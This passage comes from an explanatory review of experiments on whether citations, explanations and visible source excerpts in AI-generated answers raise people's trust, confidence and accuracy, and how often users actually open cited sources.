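Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The trust score was the average of the five ratings, with bias reversed. The accuracy ratings were still opinions, and the experiment did not test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

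References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points, both small effects on a seven-point scale. The main analysis gives a p-value below 0.001 for trust, but it treats the nine ratings from each person as independent. A second test, which repeatedly reassigned people to groups at random, gives 0.030, so references probably do raise trust slightly.

Li and Aral tested bad references by replacing one link in each of seven answers, using a broken link in five and a link to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the reference group saw three altered answers, chosen at random, and the original versions of the other four. Trust was 0.021 points lower with a bad link, but the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.01, so one bad link didn't cancel the benefit of having references.

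This result is narrower than the paper's claim that references increase trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated. The researchers changed only one link per answer, so the result can't show how people would react if every reference were false. The estimate for irrelevant links alone is also very imprecise because it rests on two answers.

Participants with references spent 5.9 seconds longer per answer, with most of the difference in the first three answers. They also clicked slightly more often, but the count included every click on the page, even those on the rating questions, so it doesn't show how many people opened a source.

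The researchers left the other two of the nine answers unaltered because they were already wrong. The one on vaccines gave a much narrower age range for a booster than the article it cited. In the other, Google's AI recommended higher spending and lower taxes to fight inflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Raters could have noticed the mistake from that title, but this was one of only three answers in which references significantly raised trust.

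### How much an unread citation should count

Higher trust isn't always a mistake. If an AI system can usually find a source for its right answers and seldom for its wrong ones, the citation is informative even to someone who doesn't open it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being right, given a citation = odds before × P(citation | right) / P(citation | wrong)

Suppose that 80% of a system's answers are right. If it attaches citations to 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, only about 81% of its cited answers will be right. If it still cites 95% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones, that share rises to about 90%.

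In both experiments, the researchers decided who saw citations, and an answer was equally likely to be right with or without them. The fraction in the formula was therefore 1, and a citation gave participants who didn't read it no reason to change their minds. They may have been used to trusting claims more when they come with a source, which is reasonable elsewhere because writers who name their sources are often more careful than those who don't. That habit is less useful with a system that attaches citations to nearly everything.

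If some people had trusted good answers too little before, the extra trust could still have made their judgments more accurate, but trust ratings alone can't show whether it did.

### Links and explanations tested on accuracy

Kim and colleagues did score people's answers, using 12 two-choice factual questions, each of which fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each participant answered eight of them with help from an AI system that was right on four. The researchers had checked the linked pages and found them real, relevant and generally accurate, so this was a favourable test of citations.

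| | AI answer alone | With links | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 31.8% | 17.2% | 23.1% |
| Confidence when the AI was right (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.50 | 5.26 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.43 | 5.47 | 5.61 |
| Minutes spent when the AI was right | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
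| Minutes spent when the AI was wrong | 0.89 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.44 |

Links alone raised accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong. They also made people spend half a minute longer on wrong answers and 11 seconds longer on right ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that some participants found a conflict between the answer and the source and took time to resolve it. In written comments, 45 people said they had gone against the AI because of such a conflict.

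Adding an explanation to the links raised accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong, so the explanation improves overall accuracy if the AI is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, people would be about five points more accurate with links and an explanation than with links alone, but they would accept 77% of the wrong answers instead of 68%.

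People were more confident when the AI's answer came with links, explanations or both, even when the AI was wrong. The clearest case is adding both to a wrong answer, which raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.61, while accuracy went from 21.8% to 23.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted their own answer. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time with these explanations and 16.7% of the time with wrong explanations that were consistent (p = 0.002). But the contradictions occurred on only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

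When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no links. Those who opened a link still followed the wrong answer more often than not, and they spent about twice as long on each question. Because they chose to check, they may have been more careful or more doubtful from the start.

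In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They checked sources 30 times, and in four of those cases they still agreed with a wrong answer.

### How often people open citations

Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them.

Google users open citations even less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports from the same data that 12,593 of their 68,879 searches produced an AI summary. Users clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and on 15%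 of visits to pages without one.

The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, by which time some links may have changed. More importantly, most people who search Google aren't trying to verify anything, and the summary may have given them what they wanted.

People open few citations even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine AI systems but didn't mention the references. The students seldom used them, yet most systems averaged above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction.

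| Who | Task | How often they checked a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Google users (Chapekis and colleagues) | Their own searches | Opened one on about 1% of visits |
| Prolific workers (Ding and colleagues) | Rating trust | Pointed at one on about 10% of answers |
| Students (Ouyang and Narechania) | Judging accuracy | Clicked about 12% of the time with ChatGPT, the highest of nine systems |
| Prolific workers (Kim and colleagues) | Answering hard questions | Opened one on 22–28% of answers |

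The studies counted different things, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but people seem to check sources more often when they need to answer a question correctly. Professional raters told to read every source would presumably check more often than any of these groups, but a link alone doesn't guarantee that they will check it.

### Visible passages and hidden ones

Attached quotations might solve this problem because raters can see them without opening anything. He and Liu tested something similar in two experiments. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), 394 people questioned an AI system and wrote a short essay on a debated topic, such as universal health care. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people did the same task and had to cite at least four sources.

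In both experiments, each source had a card with its title, its website and a snippet of text. The researchers varied only where the cards appeared: in a folded list that people had to open, in a pop-up beside the citation, below the answer, or in a sidebar level with the citation. The first experiment also had a group without sources. The next table gives averages per person from the second experiment.

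| | Folded list | Pop-up | Below the answer | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the mouse moved over a card | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Times a source was opened | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Seconds spent reading sources | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |

Visible cards drew far more mouse movement, as they had in the first experiment. Some of this must be accidental, because the cursor can more easily cross cards that are always on the screen. People opened sources most often when the snippets were hidden in a folded list, and least often when a snippet popped up beside the citation. The order was the same in the first experiment, with 0.85 clicks per person for the folded list and 0.32 for the pop-up.

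A visible passage therefore seems to replace some visits to the source. That saves time if the passage contains what the reader needs, but fewer people will find any qualification it leaves out.

Card placement had no significant effect on trust or confidence in the second experiment. It may have affected the essays, which an AI system scored for critical thinking, not factual accuracy. Essays written with the sidebar scored better relative to those written with the folded list as the number of citations grew. The published estimates imply that the sidebar overtook the list at roughly 18 citations, and participants saw about 26 on average.

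He and Liu report that in their first experiment, the sidebar made people agree more with the claim they were writing about. This would be worrying, because a more persuasive display isn't necessarily more informative. However, the estimate of 1.89 (on the model's log-odds scale) seems to describe an answer with no citations, and it falls by 0.06 with each citation, so little of it would be left at 26 citations.

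Neither experiment compared a visible quotation with a bare link on questions with right and wrong answers. The snippets also came from the search tool and weren't necessarily selected to support a particular claim.

### Excerpts for and against a claim

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, built an interface that chooses passages for each claim in an AI answer. When a reader clicks on a cited sentence, the interface splits it into separate claims and lists excerpts from the cited papers that support or contradict each one. Another click opens the paper at the highlighted excerpt, next to a short explanation of how it bears on the claim. If an excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can often open excerpts from that paper too. GPT-5.1 picked and sorted the excerpts.

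Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with this interface, and ten minutes on another with a chat tool that had the same papers loaded. They then rewrote each claim from memory to match the evidence. A doctoral student who didn't know which tool they had used graded the rewritten claims.

The revised claims scored an average of 4.00 with the excerpts and 2.87 with the chat tool. For factual correctness, they scored 4.13 and 3.07. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants also recognised more of the evidence after using the excerpts (51.3%) than after using the chat tool (17.3%), but Kambhamettu and colleagues had picked the test items from the new interface, which gave it an advantage.

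Participants in this study still went to the source when excerpts were visible. They opened a median of 20 excerpts in the original papers, and six participants scrolled or clicked to other parts of a paper. This is probably largely because they had to review the evidence and knew they would have to explain it. They were also used to reading research papers. A single click took them to the exact passage, which takes much less effort than opening a web page and searching it.

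The improvement can't be credited to the quotations alone, because the interface also supplied explanations and pointed out contradictions, and the chat tool gave its own answers with links into the papers. Eight of the 30 revised claims mentioned evidence on both sides. Six of these came from people using the new interface, all of whom had looked at the contradicting excerpts.

### When higher confidence is justified

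Confidence is justified when it matches how often people are right. Invented figures for a rater who judges 100 claims show how confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same. A lower Brier score means stated confidence was closer to the outcomes. In the last two columns, a second rater rechecks every claim the first is less than 80% sure about.

| | Judged correctly | Stated confidence | Brier score | Claims rechecked | Mistakes not rechecked |
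|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 70 | 70% on every claim | 0.21 | 100 | 0 |
| Citations only reassure | 70 | 90% on every claim | 0.25 | 0 | 30 |
| Citations improve judgment | 90 | 90% on every claim | 0.09 | 0 | 10 |
| Citations show which claims are doubtful | 70 | 90% on half, 50% on half | 0.17 | 50 | 5 |

In the second row, the rater is much more confident but no more accurate, and their Brier score is as bad as if they had said 50% every time. The harm is greatest if an organisation uses confidence to decide what to recheck, because none of the 30 mistakes now gets rechecked. In the third row, the same rise in confidence is justified because accuracy rose too.

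The last row shows that citations can be useful even if accuracy doesn't change. The rater is 90% sure of 50 claims and gets 45 of them right. The rater is undecided on the other 50 and gets 25 right. Average confidence is still 70%, but a second rater who checks only the undecided claims will now see 25 of the 30 mistakes.

Real results fall between these cases. Bowman and colleagues' participants had good reason to become more confident because their accuracy also rose, but they were still sometimes certain of wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues' students accepted more wrong answers when they saw highlights, so greater confidence in those answers would not have been justified.

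Kim and colleagues' participants were more accurate with links, so some of their added confidence was justified. But their confidence did little to show where the AI had failed. With links alone, people answered 73.4% of questions correctly when the AI was right and only 31.8% when it was wrong, yet their average confidence barely changed, from 5.50 to 5.43. Rechecking only the answers that people felt unsure about would have missed many of the AI's mistakes.
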